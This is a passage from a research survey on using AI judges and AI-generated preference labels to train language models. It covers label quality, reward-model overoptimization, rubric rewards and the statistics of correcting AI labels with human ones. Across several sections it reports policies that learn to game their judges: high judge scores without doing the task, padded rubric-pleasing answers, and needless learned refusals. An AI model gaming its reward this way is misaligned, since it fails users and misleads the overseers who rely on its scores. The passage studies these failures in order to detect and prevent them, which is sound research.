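A large positive gap means the label fits the general pattern in the data. If GPT-4o preferred answer A but the reward model scores A at 0.3 and B at 0.9, the gap is −0.6 and the label is probably wrong. The software reverses the labels with the most negative gaps and sends the next most doubtful pairs to people to label. A new reward model then trains on the pairs with large positive gaps and on the human labels, which are repeated several times to give them more weight. The cycle repeats with new suspicious pairs.

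The process depended on the human labels. Over five rounds without them, the reward model's accuracy on dialogue rose only from 75.0% to 75.7%, compared with 87.7% when they were included. The mixture may have beaten a full set of human labels because the filtering also removed doubtful human judgments, the explanation Xu and colleagues prefer.

However, the study's human labels may have been unusually easy to predict. The final reward model matched 91.8% of the held-out labels on the dialogue data, while Google's reward models trained on human labels matched 72% to 76% on data from the same source. No human raters evaluated the finished models, so the ranking depends on Claude's judgments.

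Two other studies suggest that ordinary human labels are so noisy that even a tiny model's labels can work as well. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) found that labels from OPT-125M, an old model with 125 million parameters, worked about as well as human labels, or better, for training student models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Replacing OPT-125M with a labeler ten times larger, or with Llama 3 8B, made little difference for the smallest student.

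*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports similar results from a test in which a separate reward model scored the students. On Anthropic's combined data, a 1.3-billion-parameter student scored 65.9 when trained on OPT-125M's labels and 64.4 when trained on human labels. Keeping only the 30% of AI labels in which OPT-125M was most confident raised the score to 67.7.

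These tiny labelers don't replace people entirely, since OPT-125M was first trained on a portion of the human labels in the 2026 study. A model this small can probably learn the main pattern in those labels but not each worker's random mistakes, so its labels are similar but more consistent. That would explain why the size of the labeler mattered so little.

AI labels are not all equally good for training. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) compares two pipelines that differ only in how the AI produced its preference labels. The resulting policies differed substantially, which the paper attributes to label noise.

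### Human labels made with AI help

The strongest evidence for human labels comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025), a project that used AI heavily to make those labels. A team at Skywork AI collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, most of them containing text written by language models. The team wanted to identify which labels to trust and train reward models on the resulting data.

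In the first stage, human annotators labeled fewer than a million pairs of answers. For each pair, language models wrote notes on the type of task, how objective and controversial it was, what a user would want and how to judge the answers. The annotators corrected these notes and chose the better answer. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could ask a chatbot for help but couldn't let it make the decision.

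The human labels served as a test for a reward model trained on AI labels. Where the reward model failed or was unsure, the software looked for similar pairs in the unchecked data. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the answer people chose, then

number of similar pairs = 8 if p is at most 0.5, otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

The team added eight new pairs for each pair the reward model got wrong, four for a pair with p = 0.6, and one for a pair with p = 0.9. A group of language models labeled the new pairs after reading up to eight similar examples with human labels. The team ran this cycle eight times.

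In the second stage, software sorted the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help. It kept existing labels that matched the predictions of the best reward model from the first stage and sent the others to the AI judges. A separate reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, provided another filter. About 26 million pairs were left. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed.

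To find out which steps mattered, the team repeated the first cycle with different kinds of labeling and measured the reward model's average benchmark score.

| Kind of labeling | Gain in points | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 0.1 | Starting reward model |
| AI, shown similar human-labeled pairs | 0.9 | AI only |
| Human | 2.3 | Starting reward model |
| **Separate test of human methods** | | |
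| Human, given only the conversation and two answers | 0.4 | Starting reward model |
| Human, also given the AI's notes | 1.1 | Starting reward model |
| Human, also using search and AI tools | 3.2 | Starting reward model |

The bare human comparison, which is what most people mean by a human preference label, scored only 0.4 points higher than AI alone. That gain may be due to chance, because each human method used a different set of pairs, and the choice of set alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points. Most of the benefit came when people checked the answers with tools.

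The usual contrast between human and AI labels is hard to maintain when AI helps people label. In the best version, AI wrote the criteria, helped check the facts and often assessed the answers beforehand, and a person made the final choice. OpenAI's ban on AI tools rules this out and could make labels on programming questions worse.

Liu and colleagues also had different labelers judge the human-checked pairs again. AI alone matched the original labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for people without AI tools, and 93% and 84% for AI guided by human labels and similar examples. The comparison somewhat favors the guided AI, because people made the original labels with the same kinds of tools.

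The advantage of human guidance grew over the eight cycles. With AI filtering alone, the reward model's average score rose from 71.0 to 74.2. With human guidance it reached 79.0, or 83.0 when the team also reversed the rejected labels and put those pairs back. Fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which implies roughly 100,000 labels, well under 1% of the final dataset.

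AI judges may need this guidance less as they improve. When all the language models used in the project voted together, they averaged 86.0 on seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 for the 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 26 million pairs. By the end, the voting group included models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, which were stronger than the judges in the first cycle. The team couldn't afford to run the newest reasoning models over all the data, however, so the gain from AI alone may have been only 0.1 points because the judges available for that test were weaker.

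Better reward models don't always produce better policies. When the Skywork team used its 8-billion-parameter reward model to train Qwen 2.5 7B, the average over four chat benchmarks rose from 40.0 to 52.3, compared with 49.0 for the best of the team's older reward models. But when Melikidze and colleagues used scores from a Skywork-V2 reward model as preference labels, their trained models became significantly worse, even though the reward model had beaten their AI judge on RewardBench 2. They kept the AI judge.

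*PrivacyAlign* (2026) describes a more direct way to show human judgments to an AI judge, used in training AI agents to handle private information. Two to six people first judge two reference answers to each prompt. Before comparing the policy's new answers to that prompt, the AI judge reads those people's annotations. The human labels can then influence a judgment without anyone training a reward model on them.

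### Why the results differ

Differences in the quality of the human labels explain much of the disagreement. Google's AI labels tied with bare human comparisons, and in Skywork's test such comparisons were only slightly better than AI labels. The large human advantage appeared when people had the time and tools to check. A developer who can only afford quick crowdwork probably loses little by switching to AI labels on everyday tasks, but one who pays for careful checking may lose a good deal.

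The better source of labels also depends on what the developer wants to predict. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of about 40 public datasets. The model trained on 100,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena was the best at predicting other votes from the same site. It was 69.4% accurate, compared with 64.4% for the model trained on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels. But on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore style and judge the content, the model trained on human votes scored 58.4 and the one trained on UltraFeedback scored 71.8. The datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the labels may not explain all of the difference in scores.

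Specialist labels did better than public votes. Training on Nvidia's HelpSteer3 gave an average score of 68.2 over seven benchmarks, while training on UltraFeedback gave 68.8 with about eight times as many pairs.

The direct comparisons give little evidence about the largest models. The largest student model with a stated size had 13 billion parameters, and several had fewer than two billion. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) still cites Google's experiment as the evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue. Companies such as OpenAI and Google have the human labels and computing power to repeat that experiment with a current model and expert raters. The test would be most useful on long technical answers, where a quick reader and a careful checker are most likely to disagree.

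## What happens when an AI judge supplies the reward during training

The AI judges in the experiments above mostly labeled a fixed set of answers. Supplying the reward during training is harder, because the policy keeps generating new answers and shifts toward whichever ones score highest. An error that is rare in a fixed dataset can therefore become common in the trained model's answers.

Suppose a judge badly overrates one kind of useless answer, and the policy writes such an answer once in 1,000 attempts. In a fixed dataset, the error affects about 0.1% of the answers, and the developer would hardly notice. But if the developer has the policy write n answers and keeps only the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping a useless answer is

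chance = 1 − 0.999^n

That is 0.8% for 8 answers, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000.

Reinforcement learning gets to the same place in small steps. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

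Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If seven answers score 5 and one scores 9, the highest-scoring answer has an advantage of 2.65 and the others −0.38. It would have the same advantage with a score of 5.1, because the formula divides by the spread of the scores. A tiny scoring error can therefore have a large effect on the update, making the policy slightly more likely to write the overrated answer at the next step.

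### A stronger judge in place of the truth

Researchers need a separate measure of quality throughout training to tell whether a policy is improving or only learning to score well with its judge, but human ratings are too expensive to collect that often. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth. They used this "gold-standard" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained much smaller reward models on the labels. They then trained a policy against a small reward model and scored the same answers with the gold-standard model, without using those scores in training.

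The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the training score went on rising. The decline followed a regular curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. (It is the average of the logarithm in the usual drift penalty.) If the policy stays the same and the developer keeps the best of n answers, then

KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1) / n

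gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of 1 and 0.2, the best of 10 answers has a gold score of 0.90, the best of 1,000 has 1.25 and the best of 60,000 has 1.16. For reinforcement learning, the last d in the formula becomes ln d.

Ordinary random error can't explain the fall. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then on average

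quality above average = score above average × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the reward model's random errors have the same variance as true answer quality, an answer that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point better than average. A higher score still indicates a better answer, so quality can fall while the score rises only if the reward model makes some other kind of error, such as a consistent bias.

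Larger reward models and more labels raised the peak. A penalty for drifting from the starting model had about the same effect as stopping early. DPO has the same problem, even though it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that nearly the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard.

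### Judges that reason and judges that don't

Liu and colleagues at Meta applied this design to modern AI judges. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. It scored answers from the Tülu 3 preference data from 0 to 9, and the team used about 164,000 of these examples to train judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The judges needed as much computing as the policies they scored.

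Some of the judges learned to give a score immediately. Others learned to reason first, by imitating the gold standard's written reasoning and then through reinforcement learning, with

reward = 1 − (judge's score − gold score)² / 81

A judge that gave a 7 when the gold-standard score was 9 received a reward of 0.95. This second stage mostly taught the judges to follow the required format.

The judges then supplied the reward for training three policies: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. Training lasted up to 1,200 steps, and the gold standard scored the policies' answers to 1,000 prompts not used in their training.

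Every judge that scored without reasoning failed. Most policies eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores rose and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it, and neither did a drift penalty.

The 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges that reasoned only appeared to solve the problem. Policies trained with them scored well with both their own judge and the gold standard. Their gold scores grew slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. But the policies had learned to get high scores from judges without doing the task. The Llama policy did this consistently in the 100 outputs the researchers inspected. Rewriting the gold standard's instructions several times did not fix its scoring.

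The outputs also earned high scores from a judge outside the experiment. Arena-Hard v2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.6% on creative writing, just above DeepSeek-R1 and a little below OpenAI's o3, but 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, did well on the hard prompts too, scoring 86.2%, almost level with o3. The two Qwen policies from the main experiment did worse on the benchmark, which the researchers attribute to differences between the starting models.

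For a user, then, the reasoning judges failed too, and in a way that was harder to detect. They were trained on the gold standard's reasoning, so they may share its weaknesses. Checking a policy against a gold-standard judge can reveal that it has exploited an error in the weaker judge, but this misses errors that both judges make.

### Why agreement on fixed data didn't predict the outcome

Before training any policies, the team measured how well each judge agreed with the gold standard on 738 examples. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100.

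| Judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Gold scores of the policies it trained |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold standard | 89.7 | Similar collapse |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the gold standard's reasoning | 86.0 | Similar collapse |
| 8B, brief reasoning | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking than with medium reasoning |
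| 8B, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but below those with long reasoning |
| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a very high level |
| 8B, long reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a very high level |

A developer who chose a judge by its agreement would have picked the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning over the 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning, and the policies trained with it would have collapsed. Two of the 8-billion-parameter judges had identical agreement but led to different training outcomes.

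The 738 examples came from the same source as the judges' training data, and ordinary models wrote the answers before any policy was trained to get high scores. By step 1,000, the policy was writing answers unlike any in that sample. An average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. A judge that is slightly wrong about many answers may be safer than one that is nearly always right but makes one large error that the policy can find.

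Other experiments confirm that a judge's scores on fixed data poorly predict how good a policy it will train. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight reward models that scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on that benchmark. The policies they trained scored almost equally, between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score. *R-Align* (2026) likewise reports that a judge's label accuracy is a poor predictor of policy quality. A measure that also includes the judge's stated reasons did much better, with a correlation of 0.947 on HelpSteer3. This fits the Meta results, where judges that had imitated the gold standard's reasoning behaved differently from judges that had learned only its scores.

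### When the judge knows the answer

Reward hacking is much less of a problem when the judge only has to check whether an answer matches a known solution. In *Beyond Reasoning* (May 2026), Yang, Zang and colleagues trained models to answer short factual questions from memory. Qwen2.5 72B compared each answer with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 or 0. On the Natural Questions dataset, accuracy rose from 30% to 46% for Llama 3.1 8B, and by 13 to 14 points for OLMo and Qwen models of similar size. When software that required an exact match replaced the judge, the gains were only one to four points, partly because it rejected correct answers that were worded differently.

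The same judge supplied the rewards and measured the results, so the team had people check 200 outputs, half from before training and half from after. The judge accepted no answer that people rejected. Its agreement with people rose from 89% to 95%, and it should have fallen if the policy had been exploiting the judge. But only 36 of the answers from after training were wrong, so the judge could be accepting up to about 8% of wrong answers and still make no mistake in this small sample. The answers were also very short, which left the policy few ways to earn a reward without giving the right name or date.

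Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found that policies could still exploit some judges that had a known solution, and that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers didn't predict which of these judges could be exploited.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compares judges with and without known solutions in 814 training runs. The models could answer a factual question or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one scored 0, and "I don't know" scored 0.5. A lenient judge accepted so many wrong answers that the models never learned to abstain, so Yue and Vance raised the judge's threshold for accepting an answer.

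One strict judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a 96% probability of being correct and its threshold was above 98%. It rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. After training, Llama 3.1 8B refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before, on questions it had never trained on. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right capital for 94% of the ones it had refused, so training hadn't erased this knowledge. When the same judge was given the correct answers, the models trained with it refused none.

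To test whether the verdicts caused the refusals, the researchers set all 12 by hand and changed nothing else. Among questions about former capitals that Llama could answer correctly, it refused 31% when all 12 answers were accepted, 85% when four were rejected, and 97% when all 12 were rejected. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges rejected the same answers.

When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorized it for that question and behaved normally on new ones. Isolated label errors like this therefore do little harm beyond the training questions, but if the judge is biased against a whole category, the model learns that bias as a general rule.

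The reward may also not need to draw on outside knowledge of the correct answers. In the same study, Yue and Vance had the untrained model answer each question many times, then rewarded it during training for giving its most common answer, or for abstaining where its answers disagreed. With no labels and no judge, this earned almost the same reward on new questions as training with the answer key. The method depends on counting identical answers, so it would be hard to use for essays or advice.

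### Rubrics as rewards

Most open-ended requests have no answer key, but a rubric can partly take its place.

Gunjal and colleagues weighted their criteria and covered common mistakes. They also wanted each criterion to draw on expert knowledge and make sense on its own. In one experiment, they trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
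|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer produced about two thirds of the total gain over a plain rating. The best rubrics added another four points, and rubrics written by a model were as good as those written by people if the model had seen a reference answer. Using one generic list of criteria for all prompts did worse than writing criteria for each prompt. But HealthBench grades with rubrics, so it favors models that trained on them. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain over a plain rating was at most 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

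Longer rubrics aren't necessarily better. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied an existing collection in which most rubrics had at least seven criteria. Deleting some criteria changed a judge's accuracy by less than half a point. In their alternative method, a model compares two answers with a known preference, lists the differences with quotes as evidence, and writes a few criteria that explain the preference. The method discards these criteria if a judge using them picks the wrong answer. The resulting judges did well on fixed benchmarks, but the team didn't use them to train a policy.

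*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two ways rubric training goes wrong. In the first, the judge misapplies the rubric. In the study, Qwen2.5 7B was trained on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Every 25 steps, a panel of three leading models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini and medical questions, all three rejected 39% of these judgments at the start and 65% by the end. With gpt-oss-120b, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. A typical mistake was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

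The other problem is the rubric itself. After medical training with the stronger judge, panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers became more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

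The likely reason is that 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can easily list the facts a good answer should mention, but listing everything it should leave out is nearly impossible. The policy therefore learned to write long answers that touched on every point. The study shows a correlation and did not test this explanation directly, but the explanation fits the numbers and suggests that a more accurate judge would not be enough.

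When some training tasks have checkable answers, developers can combine automatic checks with an AI judge's scores. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a project that used automatic checks for problems with definite solutions and rubrics for open questions. The project got better results with both than with either alone.

### How the judge states its verdict

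A judge can also be useful in training without being especially accurate. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained two small Qwen policies with rubrics and varied only the form of the judge's verdict. One test compared having the judge mark each criterion true or false with having it rate each one from 0 to 10.

Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight where the judge was gpt-oss-20b, even though they made that judge less accurate in every setting. Ratings seem to help because they produce fewer ties, so a slightly less accurate judge may be more useful if it separates the answers. Suppose eight answers score 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. Fifteen of the 28 possible pairs are tied, and the policy learns nothing about which of the top six answers is best. If all eight tie, every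 advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

The researchers also tested whether the judge should give its critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. Giving the verdict first and the critique afterward produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, and the benefit was clearest with the weaker judge, Qwen2.5 3B. When the critique comes first, a poor one may lead a weak judge to a poor verdict. The finding seems to conflict with Meta's results, but Meta's judges had learned to reason from a much stronger model. The advantage of verdict-first over no critique is harder to explain, since text written after a verdict can't change it. The prompt's wording may have made a difference, or the result may be chance, because many of the gaps between settings were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

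### When to stop and what to check

The length of training matters in nearly all of these experiments, because a policy takes time to learn to exploit a judge's errors. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, grade them every 20 steps. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on medical rubrics, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell from about 67% to 46% by step 600.

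This divergence is good evidence of reward hacking, unlike the size of the gap between the two judges. If GPT-4o-mini just gave higher scores than Claude, the gap would be there throughout, but Claude's scores wouldn't fall.

The team's remedy was to remove a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. On the four-part rubric for the Reddit post about a first date, summary A scored 1.6 out of 2.9, or 0.55. Without the criterion about bicycles, it scores 1.6 out of 2.6, or 0.62. A different criterion may be missing at the next step, so the policy can't rely on one trick to earn the same points every time. On science questions, this left the final score at about 53% instead of 46%. The decline was smaller but still 16 to 18 points. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defective criteria before training starts, which a developer could combine with dropping criteria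 at random.

The simplest remedy is to stop training near the peak, if the developer can find it. The training score can't show where the peak is because it keeps rising. A stronger judge can, but it costs more to run. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a cheaper signal that needs no second judge. The policy generates answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the software measures how much less probable those answers are under the same policy without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's requirements. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

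These signals might all have missed the problem at Meta, where the stronger judge's score kept rising. The researchers discovered it by reading the outputs. Reading 100 outputs takes 55 minutes at 33 seconds each, the pace of Bansal's crowdworkers, while a full training run took 120 hours. If 5% of a policy's outputs are bad in the same way, a random sample of 100 will include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. But the policies' gold scores rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps, so a single check halfway through might have found nothing.

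Human labels already used to adjust a judge are a poor substitute for new ones when testing it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who adjusted a judge's instructions until it matched 80% of human labels on a small sample, but it matched 51.9% on the full set.

Even fresh checks can miss a problem that looks like good behavior. Only 17 of the 750 training questions in Yue and Vance's experiment were about the capital of a former state, so a sample of 100 similar questions would include about two. A reader would see the model answer "I don't know" twice and probably approve of the caution. To notice the problem, someone would have to compare the trained model's refusals with what it could answer before training.

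## How many human labels AI feedback can save

Developers who rely on AI labels still need some human labels, at least to check the AI's. They can use statistical theory to estimate how many, but nearly all of the relevant theory concerns evaluation, where the labels measure an average, such as how often a new model's answers beat an old model's. Applying the results to training requires some extrapolation.

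### What random error costs

Suppose an AI judge reverses the correct verdict at random in a share e of comparisons. Then

recorded win rate = e + (1 − 2e) × true win rate

If e is 25%, a true win rate of 60% shows up as 55%. Random error pulls every win rate toward 50% but leaves it on the correct side. A developer who knows e can undo the shrinkage by dividing by 1 − 2e, but this also magnifies the sampling error. For win rates near 50%, the same precision therefore requires

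labels needed = labels needed without error / (1 − 2e)²

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version for judges that err more often in one direction than the other. In the table, each AI label costs one cent.

| Judge's random error rate | AI labels that replace one error-free label | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.6 cents |
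| 25% | 4 | 4 cents |
| 40% | 25 | 25 cents |
| 45% | 100 | $1 |

If a human label costs $1, the low end of Lambert's range, a judge with purely random errors is the better buy until it is wrong 45% of the time. (The comparison even flatters the human labels, since it treats them as free of error.)

A developer who only wants to rank models doesn't need to know e. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) ranked the ten leading models of mid-2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, after replacing the answer key with one that was right 60% of the time and random otherwise. The ranking barely changed. It changed a great deal when they used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key, even though those were right 79% of the time.

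### Why more labels don't remove bias

Llama's errors did more damage because they weren't random. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and uses its own answers as the key. Model A gets those 80 right plus five more, and model B gets them right plus 15 more. Each extra correct answer contradicts the key and loses a point, so A scores 95 and B, the better model, scores 85. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking always reverses like this if every model also gets right all the questions the judge gets right. A longer test of the same kind would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

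The usual formula for the accuracy of an average shows what volume can and can't do:

expected squared error = bias² + variance of one label / number of labels

Suppose the true win rate is near 50%, so that one label has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the judge's verdicts are off by three percentage points on average. With 1,000 AI labels, the expected squared error is 0.0009 + 0.00025, for a typical error of 3.4 points. With 100,000 it is 3.0 points, and no number of labels brings it lower. Unbiased human labels have only the second term, which reaches the same level when

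0.25 / n = 0.03², so n = 278

About 280 human labels therefore give a better estimate than any number of AI labels from this judge. The human labels cost $280 at $1 each, while 100,000 AI labels cost $1,000 at one cent each. It takes about 25 human labels to do better than a judge that is off by ten points, and about 2,500 if the judge is off by one point.

The calculation assumes that people independently label a random sample of the same comparisons and that their average has no bias. Disagreement between them doesn't invalidate it if the developer wants to know what share of people prefer the new model, because the variance of 0.25 already includes that disagreement. But their average is biased if they share a taste for flattery and the developer wants to know which answers are correct. The calculation also assumes that the developer doesn't know the size of the judge's bias, since a known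 bias can be subtracted. If the judge overrates every model by the same amount, the ranking is still right.

A judge's agreement rate is a poor measure of its bias. If a judge agrees with people on 85% of comparisons, its errors may cancel out, or they may all favor the same model and raise that model's win rate by 15 points. Without knowing more about the errors, a developer could trust the ranking of two models only if their true scores were more than 30 points apart.

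### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Human labels can also measure the bias in the AI labels instead of replacing them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this, with examples from fields such as astronomy and ecology. For an average, the formula is

estimate = AI average on the large sample − (AI average − human average on the small sample)

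Suppose an AI judge labels 10,000 pairs of responses and gives the new model a win rate of 56%. On another 280 pairs, labeled by both the judge and people, the judge's labels give a win rate of 55% and the human labels give 52%. The judge's figure is three points too high on those pairs, so the corrected estimate is 53%. The correction works regardless of why the judge errs, provided both samples are drawn at random from the same source, because the judge's bias is then the same on average in both.

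The correction has its own sampling error, which depends on how much the two kinds of label differ:

variance = variance of AI labels / size of large sample + variance of (AI label − human label) / size of small sample

If the judge and the people disagree on 15% of pairs, the difference between their labels has a variance of about 0.15, compared with 0.25 for a human label alone. The standard error falls from 3.0 points to 2.4, so 280 human labels combined with the AI labels give the same precision as about 450 human labels alone. That saves $170 in human labels, but the AI labels cost $103. With specialists at $10 per label, the saving would be $1,700, and the AI labels would still cost $103.

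When the disagreement exceeds about 25%, this basic version is less precise than the human labels alone. A refined version gives the AI labels a weight, which drops toward zero for an uninformative judge. With the best weight and plenty of AI labels,

share of human labels saved = (correlation between AI and human labels)²

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) propose choosing automatic judges by their squared correlation with human scores, and test this on machine translation. They compute the correlation on the differences between two systems' scores on the same text. A correlation of 0.7 saves 49% of the human labels and 0.9 saves 81%, but saving 99% takes a correlation of 0.995. Even a judge that tends to prefer the worse translation can save labels, because its negative correlation becomes positive when squared.

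For random errors near a 50% win rate, the correlation is 1 − 2e, where e is the judge's error rate. A judge that is wrong a quarter of the time therefore has a correlation of 0.5 and saves only a quarter of the human labels. If the developer already knew the error rate, four of the judge's labels could replace one error-free label, so the human labels are mostly needed to find out how the judge errs.

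Disagreement among people also limits how many human labels AI feedback can save. Even a perfect judge has to be checked against people's noisy votes, because the developer can't tell that it is perfect. On MT-Bench, a perfect judge would match a single person about 89% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.78 and a saving of 61%. On MultiPref, where people agreed with each other much less, the same calculation gives a saving of 28%.

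### The limit of a factor of two

Dorner and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong scores and randomly chosen cases, no unbiased method beats the weighted version above. They also prove that if the judge agrees with the true scores no more often than the evaluated model is right, the squared correlation is at most one half. In that case, AI labels can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many AI labels the developer buys.

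An example shows where the half comes from. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. A judge whose verdicts are also right 90% of the time makes 100 errors, the same as the number of wrong answers. In the most useful case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers, and its errors are all rejections of right ones. Every answer it approves is then right, but half of the 200 answers it rejects are also right.

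variance before the verdict: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

variance left after the verdict: 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05

The developer still needs 0.05 / 0.09, or 56%, of the human labels. As the model's accuracy approaches 100%, this share falls toward 50% but never reaches it. Other judges with the same accuracy save fewer labels. One that approves 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones saves 20%. One that approves every answer is also right 90% of the time, but it saves none.

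The limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of ten if the judge makes a fifth as many errors as the model it evaluates. This can happen when a strong model judges a weak one, or when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as when the solution is already known. A developer whose model is better than every available judge can benefit only if the task is easy to check.

In practice the savings were often smaller than the bound. On MMLU, judges from 2024 reduced the number of labels needed by less than a factor of two, except when the strongest judge evaluated Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its single answer increased the savings, and raised the factor slightly above two for Llama 3 70B as well. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. The theorem's condition often fails on MT-Bench,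 since a model can win half its comparisons while the judge agrees with people on 85% of them. But if the judge's errors are random, 85% agreement near a 50% win rate saves 49% of the labels, which is close to the 50% limit the theorem would set.

### When the bias can't be found

Some corrections use no human labels. For example, a developer can try to remove a judge's preference for long answers by adding a length term to the Bradley-Terry formula and estimating it from the judge's verdicts. But Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that the verdicts contain no information about that term if each answer has its own quality score.

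Suppose a long answer has a quality of 2, a short one has a quality of 1.5, and the judge adds a bonus of 1 for length. The gap in scores is 1.5. It would also be 1.5 if the long answer had a quality of 3 and the judge gave no bonus. Raising every long answer's quality by 1 and removing the bonus leaves the probability of every verdict unchanged. In 48 sets of real verdicts, every split between quality and bonus fitted the data equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons didn't change this.

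The software still produces a corrected ranking because it assumes that quality and length are unrelated. When better answers do tend to be longer, the correction can remove real differences in quality from the ranking. It improved results on LLMBar, a test with deliberately misleading answers, but worsened them on two datasets that were more ordinary. Position bias, unlike length bias, can be revealed by swapping the order of the answers.

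The researchers found two ways to supply the missing information. One is to have people label at least ten items and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with those labels. In 6,000 simulated decisions, this check never wrongly approved a correction. The other is to write the same content at two lengths, so that quality stays fixed while length varies. Among the 15 judges they tested, the correction helped cheap models that strongly favored elaboration, but it made no difference for the leading models.

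Reusing human labels can also go wrong. A developer might measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and apply them to another's, using

true accuracy = (share of answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted) / J

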